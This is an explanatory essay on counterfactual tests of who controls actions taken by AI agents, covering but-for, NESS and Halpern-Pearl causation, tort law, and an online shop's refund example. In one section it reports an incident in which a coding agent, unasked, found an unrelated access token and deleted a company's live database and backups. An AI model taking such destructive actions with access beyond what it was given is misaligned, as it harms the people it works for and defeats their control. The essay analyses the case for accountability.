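# Counterfactual tests of who controls an action in human-AI systems

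## What the tests are for, and one example run three ways

A counterfactual test of control is a way to find out who controlled an action by changing one party's contribution, in thought or in an experiment, and seeing whether the action changes. Courts use a version of this test to decide who caused a harm. Philosophers of action use it to work out what it takes for people to control their actions, and researchers in causal inference have given it a mathematical form. The same tests now apply to AI agents, which are software systems built around a language model that can send email, change files or move money as well as write text. When an agent makes a payment, a person, a model and some ordinary software have all contributed, and it is often unclear which of them determined whether the payment happened.

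The word "agent" does not help much in deciding who controlled an action. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition and quote two from leading companies. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's describes models as "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". Under both definitions, the software has a good deal of control. But we need evidence to tell whether it controlled a particular payment, and the answer may differ from one payment to the next with the same product, depending on what someone typed.

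### One refund, three instructions

Take an online shop that runs a support agent. The agent can read orders and complaints, write to customers and call a payment tool. One afternoon it pays a refund of 900 euros on order 114. The user is an employee of the shop, and the story has three versions, which differ in what she wrote beforehand:

- Version 1: "refund order 114 in full".
- Version 2: "resolve the complaint on order 114".
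- Version 3: "keep customers from leaving".

In version 1, the employee picks the order, the remedy and the amount. In version 2, she picks the order, and the agent picks a refund when it could have offered a replacement or a voucher. In version 3, she may never have heard of order 114. The agent searches the shop's records, finds a customer who looks likely to leave, and pays that customer.

Version 1 is close to tool use, where the person decides what to do and the system carries it out. Version 3 is close to delegated autonomy, where the person sets a goal or a limit and the system decides what to do. Falcone and Castelfranchi described this range in 1999 in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. They separated closed delegation, in which the client hands over a completely specified task simply to be carried out, from open delegation, in which the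 client leaves something for the agent to work out. A client can leave the plan open by asking only for a result, as in version 2, or can also let the agent judge whether and when to act, as in version 3. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for every degree of specification in between. They doubt that delegation to an autonomous agent is ever completely closed, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. In version 1, for example, the agent still chooses the wording of the email to the customer.

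They also explain why people delegate openly. It saves effort, and often the client lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge needed to specify the task fully. The employee in version 3 cannot name order 114 because nobody has told her about it. Language models have made this sort of delegation easy. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) contrasts older automated systems, which had fixed sets of actions and predefined workflows, with agents that interpret vague instructions and so have more discretion over the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a spectrum from work fit for a simple subroutine to agents that pursue any number of sub-goals without checks or permissions.

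A system's place on the range is separate from its ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, keep the model, the tools and the user's request fixed and vary only the user's role, from an operator who does the planning herself to an observer. They measure autonomy by how far designers let an agent run without user involvement, which is close to the range described here but not the same. For example, they rate an agent that has only a calculator as highly autonomous when it works through sums in the background, unsupervised. But if the user fixed all the sums beforehand, the agent settles nothing, and by the definition above she is using a tool.

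The people who built the system also decide part of what it does. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) uses "delegated-autonomy boundary" for the decisions about what a system may do on its own authority, under what oversight, and how control returns to people. The paper criticizes the current practice of burying these decisions in prompts, tool descriptions and runtime policies. If the shop's agent has a function for refunds but none for vouchers, a developer had already decided part of version 2, months before anyone complained about order 114.

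### Cause, control and responsibility

"Who did this?", asked about a refund, can mean who caused it, who controlled it, or who is accountable for it, and people switch between these meanings without noticing.

Events have many causes. The customer who complained is a cause of the refund, and so is the engineer who installed the agent last spring. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) wanted a concept of cause broad enough to include them all, and most of the later tests build on his analysis. People sometimes single out one cause as "the" cause because it was unusual, blameworthy, or under somebody's control. Lewis called the principles behind such choices "invidious discrimination" and declined to discuss them.

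Control takes more than causing. For a person to control an outcome, Lewis wrote in the same paper, there must be a double dependence across a fairly wide range of alternatives: the outcome depends on what she does, and what she does depends on which outcome she wants. The engineer fails this condition. Without the installation there would have been no refund, but no wish of the engineer's about order 114 made any difference to it. Having the last word is not enough either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the point about things an AI system produces for a user: keeping the final choice whether to use them does not by itself establish control over the action they carry out. (Falcone and Castelfranchi use "control" for checking that work was successful, which is a different thing again.)

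Responsibility, in the sense of having to answer for something, depends partly on what people knew or should have known. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor didn't know about. The doctor chose the treatment that caused the death, yet is perhaps not to blame. In their firing squad example, people who didn't cause a death still carry some blame for it. Ten marksmen shoot, but only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of them knows whose. Chockler and Halpern assign each marksman a degree of blame of 1/10, because they average blame over the situations that marksman considered possible. They add that a moral verdict would also need the person's intentions and the alternatives she had, which their definitions deliberately leave out.

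The shop employee in version 3 may well have to explain to her manager a 900-euro payment she never chose. Tomašev and colleagues include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in their definition of intelligent delegation. That is a sensible aim for a system designer, but it can mislead as a description of a particular case, since the authority to choose a remedy may have passed to the agent while the duty to explain it stayed with the employee.

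### Counterfactual dependence

The simplest test is whether one event depends counterfactually on another, meaning that the first would not have happened if the second had not. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Lewis made it precise by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone, by how closely they resemble the actual world. On his account, "had the employee written nothing, there would have been no refund" is true if some world with no message and no refund is closer to ours than any world with no message and a refund.

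In this definition, the closest world is one where the afternoon goes just as it did until the moment of writing, and then the employee does not write. The definition doesn't allow us to reason backwards that she would have stayed silent only if there had been no complaint, and so the customer would have been content anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) calls such reasoning backtracking, and explains that if it were allowed, two effects of a common cause would seem to cause each other.

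Lewis held that dependence between two actual events is enough for causation. He did not think it was necessary, because an event can have a cause it did not depend on, for instance when a backup would have produced the event anyway.

### Interventions and structural causal models

Logs alone can't show what depended on what. Suppose the shop's records contain no refunds on days without messages from staff. The messages may matter, or the shop may have been closed on those days and nobody complained. Similarly, a barometer's reading falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain. An intervention, like pushing the needle, sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the system to respond as it normally would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the change as "surgical", meaning that any effect on the outcome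 must pass through the variable being set.

A structural causal model shows what such a change would do. It has a set of variables and equations for how each one depends on its direct causes and on chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, where the flame level equals the gas level multiplied by 1 if someone has pressed the igniter and 0 if not. To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with a number. The meat then cooks according to the new flame level, but the gas level stays the same because the intervention affects only what depends on the flame.

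The refund example needs three variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. U is whether the user gives the instruction, A is whether the agent calls the payment tool, and R is whether the refund goes out. E stands for randomness in the model's output.

- U = 1
- A = U and E
- R = U and A

"And" gives 1 only when both sides are 1, so it works like the multiplication in the grill example. In the second line, the agent calls the tool if someone has instructed it and its output happens to be a tool call. The third line includes U as well as A because the shop's payment tool rejects any call that does not belong to a user's request.

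Chance matters because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so running version 2 again with the same message could produce a voucher. To learn what a different instruction would have done that afternoon, one has to change U and keep E the same. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, did this for an agent that configures a mobile network. Their model has four variables: the user's prompt, the agent's action, the network's response and the agent's report. Chance affects each of the last three. They saved the random numbers behind the agent's words, inferred the random factors in the network from what had happened, changed the prompt and ran everything forward through a simplified simulator. To measure the error, they compared the results with a fuller emulation of the network, rerun with the new prompt and the original random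 seed. Over 100 test cases, their method had an average error of 0.15 on data throughput, against 0.28 for running the whole system afresh with the new prompt. On delay, the errors were 0.35 and 0.52. The fresh runs did worse, even though they used the fuller emulation, because they mixed the effect of the new prompt with the effect of new random factors.

### The same verdict three times

In each version of the story, the employee wrote her message, the agent called the tool and the refund went out, so U, A, E and R all equal 1. If we set U to 0, the agent has no instruction, so A and R also become 0. If we set A to 0 instead, the employee has still written her message, but no refund goes out.

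| Intervention | Version 1: "refund order 114 in full" | Version 2: "resolve the complaint on order 114" | Version 3: "keep customers from leaving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | R = 1 | R = 1 | R = 1 |
| Set U to 0 | R = 0 | R = 0 | R = 0 |
| Set A to 0 | R = 0 | R = 0 | R = 0 |

The columns are identical. The refund depends on both the employee and the agent in all three versions, so a test of simple dependence gives the same result for tool use as for delegated autonomy. The equation for R would stay the same even if the agent were replaced by a till with a refund button, with A standing for whether the till's circuit closes, or by a human colleague who makes the payment by hand.

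Grading how much the refund depends on each contribution does not help. Chockler and Halpern assign each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. In an election won 11–0, five other votes must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. For the refund, nothing else has to change first, so the employee and the agent each score 1 in every version (the scores need not add up to 1). Measuring how far the probability of a refund drops when one contribution is missing does not help either, because it drops to zero whichever one is missing.

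In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) met the same obstacle when trying to identify the decision-makers in a causal model. They remark that intervening on almost any variable changes the distribution of outcomes. They propose looking for systems that would change their policy if their actions had different consequences. People seem to notice something that simple dependence misses. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), judgments about who caused a harm shifted with how much the instruction left open.

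The equations omit the content of the employee's message. U records only that she wrote something, so three very different messages all enter the model as a 1. The differences between the versions appear when the content is included. In version 1, changing "114" to "115" sends the money to another customer, and changing "in full" to "half" makes the amount 450 euros. In version 2, a new number directs the agent to another order, but nothing in the message determines the remedy. In version 3, the message determines neither the remedy nor the order. By Lewis's standard for control, the range of outcomes that follow the employee's wishes shrinks from version 1 to version 3.

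A good objection is that the employee in version 3 could have typed "refund order 115 in full". If that message counts among the alternatives, the outcome would have followed her wishes there too, at least for any order she knew about. The result depends on the contrast, which is the alternative substituted for what actually happened. It could be silence, a small edit to the same message, or any message she could have sent. The three versions look alike when the contrast is silence and different when it is a small edit, but they look similar again if every possible message counts. The other counterfactual tests are meant to distinguish version 1 from version 3 on a better basis than the tester's own choice of contrast.

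## The but-for test in law, and why it names too many parties

Whenever someone sues over a harm, courts have to choose a contrast, and their settled way of choosing it is the but-for test. The standard American wording is in section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs. Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks, reproduces the section, under which conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm "would not have occurred absent the conduct". Robertson (2009), in *Three Arguable Mistakes*, calls the test dominant and repeats the usual reason for it, that it "corresponds with our intuitive concept of causation".

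A court applies the but-for test in four steps. It identifies the conduct the claimant complains of. It then imagines that the conduct had not happened, or that the defendant had acted as they should have. It works out what would have followed, and decides whether the claimant would more likely than not have escaped the harm.

### The night-watchman and the hospital

The textbook example in English law is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, from the late 1960s. Three night-watchmen went to a London hospital on 1 January 1966 because they were vomiting after drinking tea containing arsenic. The casualty officer refused to examine them and sent them home (Wiss-Carline, 2026). One of them, Mr Barnett, died, and his widow sued.

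The hospital was negligent in sending the poisoned man away. To apply the but-for test, the court supposed that the hospital had admitted him and treated him with proper care. It found that he would still have died of the poison about five hours after admission, so his widow lost the case.

The correction in the second step depends on the law as well as on medicine. Even if a doctor waiting at the door with an antidote could have saved him, that would not have helped the widow's case, because hospitals owe patients reasonable care, which doesn't include keeping a doctor at the door with an antidote for arsenic. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, argues on more general grounds that what counts as a cause in fact is partly a legal question.

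The last step turns a probability into a yes or a no. If proper care would have given Mr Barnett a 60 percent chance of survival, his widow would normally have recovered in full. With a 40 percent chance, she would have recovered nothing. This matters for AI agents because their output is partly random. Say we run the shop's agent a hundred times with better instructions, and in 60 of the runs it doesn't pay the refund. Better instructions would then, more likely than not, have prevented the payment. But the answer could be different if we asked what the agent would have done that afternoon with the random numbers held fixed, as Farzaneh and colleagues held them. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks the law can cope with this uncertainty. He compares it to medical malpractice, where courts have long decided cases without knowing for certain what a treatment would have achieved.

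### Rather than what?

In *Contrastive causation in the law* (2010), the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that lawyers already think in contrasts, though they seldom spell them out. On his view, "The breach caused the damage" is short for "The breach, rather than some specific alternative, caused the damage, rather than some better outcome." We can test the longer claim by replacing the breach with the alternative and checking whether the better outcome follows.

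Take the 900-euro refund again, and suppose the shop now regrets it. Its written rules tell staff to offer a voucher first, unless a colleague has already fixed the remedy. In practice, staff ignore the rule and refund anyone who complains. Here is what would probably have happened with different things in the agent's place:

| In the agent's place | Version 1: "refund order 114 in full" | Version 2: "resolve the complaint on order 114" | Version 3: "keep customers from leaving" |
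|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No refund | No refund | No refund |
| A careful agent | Refund | Voucher | Voucher |
| A human colleague | Refund | Refund | No refund on order 114 |

The first row repeats the result of simple dependence, in which the agent is a cause every time. The second row follows the method of *Barnett*. A careful agent obeys a clear order from staff, so in version 1 the refund goes out anyway and the agent's conduct is not a cause of it. In versions 2 and 3, a careful agent would have followed the rule about vouchers, so the agent's conduct is a cause. In the third row, a colleague would have refunded the complaint in version 2 out of habit, but in version 3 would probably never have reached order 114, because few people could search all the shop's records in an afternoon.

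In the second and third rows, the agent drops out in version 1 and stays in for version 3. This apparent separation of tool use from delegated autonomy depends on the shop's rules. If the rules had told staff to prefer refunds, a careful agent in version 3 would have paid the same customer the same 900 euros. The actual agent would then no longer count as a cause, even though it would still have chosen the customer, the remedy and the amount. The careful-agent contrast shows whether carelessness made a difference, which is what a court wants to know in a negligence case, but it is a poor guide to who decided what was done. The human-colleague contrast has a similar weakness, since it shows how far the agent departed from what staff usually do.

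Schaffer's other contrast, on the outcome side, is more useful here. In version 2, the employee's message rather than silence caused a refund rather than no payment. It did not cause a refund rather than a voucher, because silence would not have produced a voucher either. The agent caused that by choosing a refund call rather than a voucher call. The employee and the agent therefore caused different aspects of the same payment. People can still disagree about which alternative to compare the message with, since the employee might have typed "send a voucher" instead of staying silent. But anyone who uses Schaffer's longer form has to name the alternative, which at least makes the disagreement explicit.

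### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the cloud provider. According to Crane, it took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups on the same volume.

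Nobody had asked for a deletion. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage of more than 30 hours that left rental firms unable to see their customers' records. Railway recovered the data by the Monday. Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main points: the token was on the user's machine, it gave access to the whole account, and Railway's API deleted data immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion.

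Take the harm to be the outage, and change one party's conduct at a time:

- **PocketOS, as the user.** If nobody had given the agent the job in staging, it would not have met the mismatched credential.
- **PocketOS, as the keeper of the token.** Without a token in that file, the agent would have had no authority to delete anything, unless it found another one. Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, wrote that the company would never have stored it had it known what else the token could do.
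- **Anthropic, as the model developer.** A model that stopped and asked about the credential would have left the volume alone.
- **Anysphere, as the maker of the tool.** If Cursor had held the command until a person approved it, somebody would have had the chance to refuse. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails against this kind of damage.
- **Railway, as the cloud provider.** With a token limited to web domains, the command would have failed. With a 48-hour delay, PocketOS could have reversed it. Railway has since added the delay.

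Everyone on the list passes the but-for test. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which scores AI incidents for insurers, derives an overlapping list from the changes that would have earned PocketOS a better rating for its controls. PocketOS would have needed the credentials, the deletion command and the backups to be out of the agent's reach or behind independent approval, and it would have needed Railway to keep the backups somewhere else.

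The but-for test does rule out some factors. The day before the deletion, Railway promoted a new connector that lets AI agents operate its service, which Crane also criticises. But the agent sent its command straight to Railway's older interface instead of using the connector, so the deletion would have happened without the promotion. Keeping the backups elsewhere would not have saved the live database, but it would probably have shortened the outage, so whether their location counts as a cause depends on whether the harm is the loss of the live database or the length of the outage.

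The people involved blamed fewer parties than the but-for test names. Crane called the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design, and put off the question of the model's part in it. Critics on social media blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Both sides can be right under the but-for test, since the deletion needed a token in the file and an agent that went looking for it. Crane also wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower powers, but Abdelwahab lists several kinds and says the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS could have prevented the deletion with more care, by picking a different token.

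Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's written "confession", which listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence for any of these counterfactuals, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its conduct even when the explanation is wrong. To learn what would have happened with a different rule or a different model, someone would have to test it.

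The answer changes again if we replace the agent with a person. Abdelwahab argues that a human engineer knows the difference between staging and production, and stops to ask for help after a mistake. If that is true, giving the job to an agent rather than an engineer caused the outage. It is a self-serving argument for a cloud provider to make, and engineers have also wiped live databases by accident.

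PocketOS set a task and the system selected a destructive way to do it, so the deletion was not tool use. Yet the user and the model developer both pass the but-for test, and the user would have passed it in the same way if Crane had typed an order to delete the volume.

### Who has to prove the counterfactual

Each line of the PocketOS list makes a counterfactual claim, which the claimant would normally have to prove in a lawsuit. Section 28 of the Restatement, as Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* sets it out, requires the plaintiff to prove factual causation even in cases about toxic substances, where doing so is notoriously hard. Claimants against AI companies often have little evidence because the companies hold most of the records. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* would rate the evidence in the PocketOS case more highly if the company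 had kept linked records of the prompt, the agent's plan, its tool calls and the credentials it used.

English judges relaxed the but-for test in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). The workers had mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and more than one employer had wrongly exposed them to the dust. Doctors could not establish whose dust had caused the cancer, so each employer could say that the worker might have fallen ill without its dust. Under that test, all of them would have escaped liability. The House of Lords let the workers sue any employer that had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament soon made each one liable in full.

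Something similar could happen if two companies' agents work in the same account, a file disappears, and no log shows which agent deleted it. Each company can say that the other's agent could just as well have done it. But the victim probably can't rely on *Fairchild*, which the UK Supreme Court later described as a "special rule" that the Lords had made because of unusual features of the disease.

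In the European Union, lawmakers have moved part of the burden by statute. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets help:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
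- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that the defect or the link is likely, and the court must presume what she could not prove.

The defendant can rebut each presumption, so the maker of an agent may have to prove that the harm would have happened even with a sound product. The maker can't reduce its liability by citing a third party's contribution to the damage, but it can cite the injured person's fault.

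The directive would not have helped PocketOS, because it covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, allows only natural persons to claim for their own damage, and excludes data used for professional purposes. The shop could not use it to recover 900 euros either.

The European Commission had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. A draft text from the Council of the European Union (2024) describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. The Commission's proposal included a presumption linking a defendant's fault to what the AI system then did or failed to do. That link is hard to prove in version 3, where the shop might easily show that the employee's instruction was careless but have no way to prove that a more careful one would have changed the agent's choice. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025,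 which leaves such claims to national law.

The position is less definite elsewhere. The Solicitors Journal reported in 2026 that there seemed to be no court case directly on point. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers whose statements don't bind judges but often influence them, published its view on liability for AI harms in July 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce expects existing English principles to be adequate, and the final statement has more on "material contribution to damage" than the draft did. This approach lets a claimant succeed by showing that the defendant's breach added materially to the harm. In the United States, Ramakrishnan proposes that a plaintiff should reach the jury without further evidence of breach when a model behaves much as a criminal would. This would help the plaintiff prove carelessness, but the plaintiff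 would still need to show that the carelessness made a difference.

These rules decide who loses when the evidence doesn't settle causation. A court that presumes a causal link can reach a fair judgment without anyone finding out what the agent would have done, so such judgments would provide little evidence about who controlled the agents' actions.

### A first filter

The usual defence of the but-for test is that it is a first filter, which removes parties whose conduct made no difference, like the hospital in *Barnett*, and was never meant to identify the one person in control. On this view, the length of the PocketOS list is not a flaw. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, describes how the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré divide the factors necessary for a harm into those that count as causes for legal responsibility and those that do not. This division is a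 separate step with its own rules. For example, Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports the UK taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the line. A company in Anthropic's position could meet the but-for test and still not be liable.

Courts also do not have to choose a single responsible party. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility for what an agent does can be divided among several companies, and a judge who finds four of them at fault can hold all four liable.

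This is a good defence of the test as law. It is harder to determine whether a person used a tool or handed over a decision, because a filter is safe only if it never rules out the party in control. The careful-agent contrast can rule that party out, as it did when the shop's rules favoured refunds. Plain removal avoids that mistake because it does not depend on how carefully anyone behaved, but it keeps everyone on the PocketOS list and both parties to every version of the refund. It can also miss the party in control when something else would have been enough to produce the same outcome.

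## Backups and joint causes: when no one passes the but-for test

Suppose two people carelessly light fires on opposite sides of a house, the fires reach it at the same time, and each is big enough to destroy it. If either person had not lit a fire, the other's fire would still have burned the house down, so under the but-for test neither person caused the loss.

In overdetermination, several causes are each enough for the outcome, so none of them alone was needed. In preemption, one cause brings about the outcome, but a backup would have done so otherwise. If two fires are heading for a house and the first destroys it an hour before the second arrives, the first has preempted the second. Whoever lit the first fire still fails the but-for test, even though that fire clearly did the damage.

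Agent pipelines contain many backups because engineers want the job done even when one part fails. They add retries, duplicate workers and people who handle whatever the software missed. Each backup makes it more likely that no single contribution was needed for the outcome.

### Two more refunds

The shop's 900-euro refund on order 114 can go wrong for the but-for test in both ways.

- **The double call.** The agent has split its work between two sub-agents, and both send a call to refund order 114. The payment tool collects calls for a minute and then pays each order that at least one call names, once. With A1 and A2 for the two calls, R = A1 or A2.
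- **The standby.** The agent pays at three o'clock. At five, a colleague goes through the day's complaints and pays by hand any refund still outstanding, so she finds nothing to do on order 114. With A for the agent's call and H for a payment by hand, H = not A, and R = A or H.

In the double call, setting A1 to 0 leaves R at 1 because of A2, and setting A2 to 0 leaves R at 1 because of A1. In the standby, setting A to 0 changes H to 1, and the customer gets the money at five.

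If both sub-agents acted on the employee's instruction, neither would have made its call without it, so she passes the but-for test even though neither sub-agent does. In the standby case, she and the agent both fail the test, because the colleague would have paid without her instruction.

Describing the outcome more exactly can make the agent pass the but-for test, but it also makes minor influences count as causes. The agent was necessary for the refund at three o'clock, though not for a refund at some point that day. By the same standard, a slow network connection that delays the payment by a second is a cause of that exact payment. A more exact description also doesn't help with the double call, since either call alone would have produced the same payment at the same moment.

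### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Hart and Honoré proposed a better repair, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in detail in 1985 as the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As Halpern (2014) describes the test in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred, and that set is sufficient for the outcome but would not be without the event.

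In the double call, a set containing only the first sub-agent's call is enough to produce the refund, and it is no longer enough if that call is removed. The same is true of the other call, so both are causes. In the standby case, the agent's call is enough by itself, so the agent is a cause. The colleague's payment never happened, so it can't belong to any set.

Halpern objects that nobody has said what "sufficient" means. In one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for her death, and the drinking alone does not, so the poisoning seems to pass the test even though David caused the death. Wright answered that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition makes the set of conditions no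 more sufficient, because Pamela dies either way. And if we may add conditions, it is hard to know where to stop, since perhaps we must also add that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) supplies the missing definition with a structural causal model. A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees that outcome whatever values the other variables take. Beckers applies this definition to one link at a time, then joins the links into a path from act to outcome. If the model has a variable for the poison killing Pamela, the path from Claire's act to the death breaks at that variable, because Pamela died before the poison could kill her.

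### Freezing part of what happened

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but ran it with part of the world held fixed. Their definition has gone through three versions, in 2001, 2005 and 2015. The latest, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out, has three conditions:

1. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
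2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the candidate, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

The second condition makes the agent a cause in the standby case. The colleague made no payment by hand, so we may hold H at 0. If we then set A to 0, no refund goes out. Halpern justifies holding variables only at their actual values with a common example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. People who say that Suzy broke the bottle point out that her rock hit it and Billy's did not. Because they are appealing to what happened, the definition lets us hold Billy's miss fixed but not suppose that he never threw.

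In the double-call case, if we remove the first call, the only other call we can hold fixed is the second, which did happen, so the refund still goes out. Removing both calls stops the refund. The cause is therefore the pair, and each call is only "part of a cause". The third condition prevents us from adding irrelevant events to the pair, such as the email to the customer.

Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each call would be a cause by itself, because we may suppose under them that the other call had never been sent. Without a further clause, this freedom would have made Billy a cause too, and Halpern and Pearl tightened that clause in 2005 after a counterexample. The 2015 version drops the clause, but under it an event may be only part of a cause. Halpern sees some benefit in this, since the definition now distinguishes an outcome that needed both events from one that either could have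 produced. Under all three versions, anything that passes the but-for test is a cause.

### Where the verdicts part

Beckers accepts neither the NESS test nor the Halpern-Pearl definition as it stands. One problem with NESS arises when the agent does not pay at three and the colleague, as the backup, pays at five. The agent's inaction is sufficient for the colleague to pay, and her payment is sufficient for the refund. Joining these two links implies that the agent caused the refund by not paying it. Beckers calls the same result absurd when it makes an assassin who doesn't shoot a cause of the victim's death.

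The proposed replacement is the counterfactual NESS test. An act is a cause if it leads to the outcome along some path of NESS links, and if some alternative act would not have led there along the same path or any part of it. In the reversed standby, the path runs from the agent through the colleague to the refund. If the agent had paid, it would have caused the refund directly, along a shorter path whose points were all on the longer one, so its inaction is not a cause. In the original standby, the agent's call is a cause because it produced the refund directly, whereas silence would have led to the refund only through the colleague, who was not on that direct path.

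The table adds two cases that I have adapted to the shop from Beckers's objections to the Halpern-Pearl definition.

| Whose contribution? | But-for | NESS | Halpern-Pearl (2015) | Counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sub-agent in the double call | No | Yes | Part of a cause | Yes |
| The agent in the standby | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent in the reversed standby | No | Yes | No | No |
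| An agent whose draft a checker refused | No | No | Part of a cause | No |
| A helper that copied the lead agent's call | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In the refused draft case, an agent drafts a refund, which goes out only if a checking agent approves it. If the checker does not approve, a colleague pays by hand. The checker refuses, so the colleague pays. Now suppose the agent had prepared no draft and the checker had approved. No refund would go out, because the tool would have nothing to pay and the approval would keep the colleague from stepping in. Neither change alone would stop the refund. The rejected draft therefore counts as part of a cause of a payment that the colleague made because the draft was rejected, which is hard to accept.

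In the last row, a lead agent sends the refund call and tells a helper to send the same call. Without the lead, neither call would be made, so the refund depends on the lead. That makes the lead a cause on its own, so the third condition prevents the helper from being part of a larger cause. Beckers takes this structure from a review by Rosenberg and Glymour, in which a gang leader orders the gang to shoot a victim and also shoots. On Halpern's definition only the leader is a cause, a result Rosenberg and Glymour call "morally intolerable".

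The definition would leave out even a helper that had studied the complaint and could have refused. Leaving out a software helper that merely repeats a call seems easier to accept, because such a helper decides nothing, but that isn't why the definition leaves it out.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that a NESS-style test and an earlier Halpern-Pearl definition agree under conditions that held in every example Halpern and Pearl had considered. But agent pipelines commonly include fallbacks that start when a check fails and helpers that copy a lead, so such disagreements may be more common there than in the philosophers' examples.

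None of the repairs distinguishes tool use from delegated autonomy. In the standby case, all three repaired tests restore both the employee and the agent as causes, whether she typed "refund order 114 in full" or "keep customers from leaving". Beckers does not try to test for control. For current AI systems, Beckers treats any action that results from the program running correctly as under the system's control, then turns to causation and belief.

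### Five models vote

Calling every contributor a cause doesn't show how much each one mattered. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is meant to measure this. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to the situation needed for the contributor to pass the but-for test.

Say the shop has five models vote on every large refund and pays if at least three vote yes. After a 5–0 vote, no model passes the but-for test, because if any one had voted no, the refund would still have passed 4–1. A model would become decisive only if two of the others switched, making the vote 3–2.

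| Vote | Other votes that must change (k) | Degree of each majority voter | Degree of each minority voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 | no minority |
| 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3–2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance, since a system is robust when no component has a high degree of responsibility for the result. So the design that protects the shop against one bad model also makes it harder to hold any one model responsible.

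The calculation assumes that each vote can change independently. If the five voters are copies of one model reading the same prompt, whatever would switch one would probably switch them all. Suppose a line in the prompt tells them to favour refunds, and without it all five would have voted no. That line has a degree of 1, while each model has 1/3. The developer who wrote the line had more influence on the refund than any of the voters.

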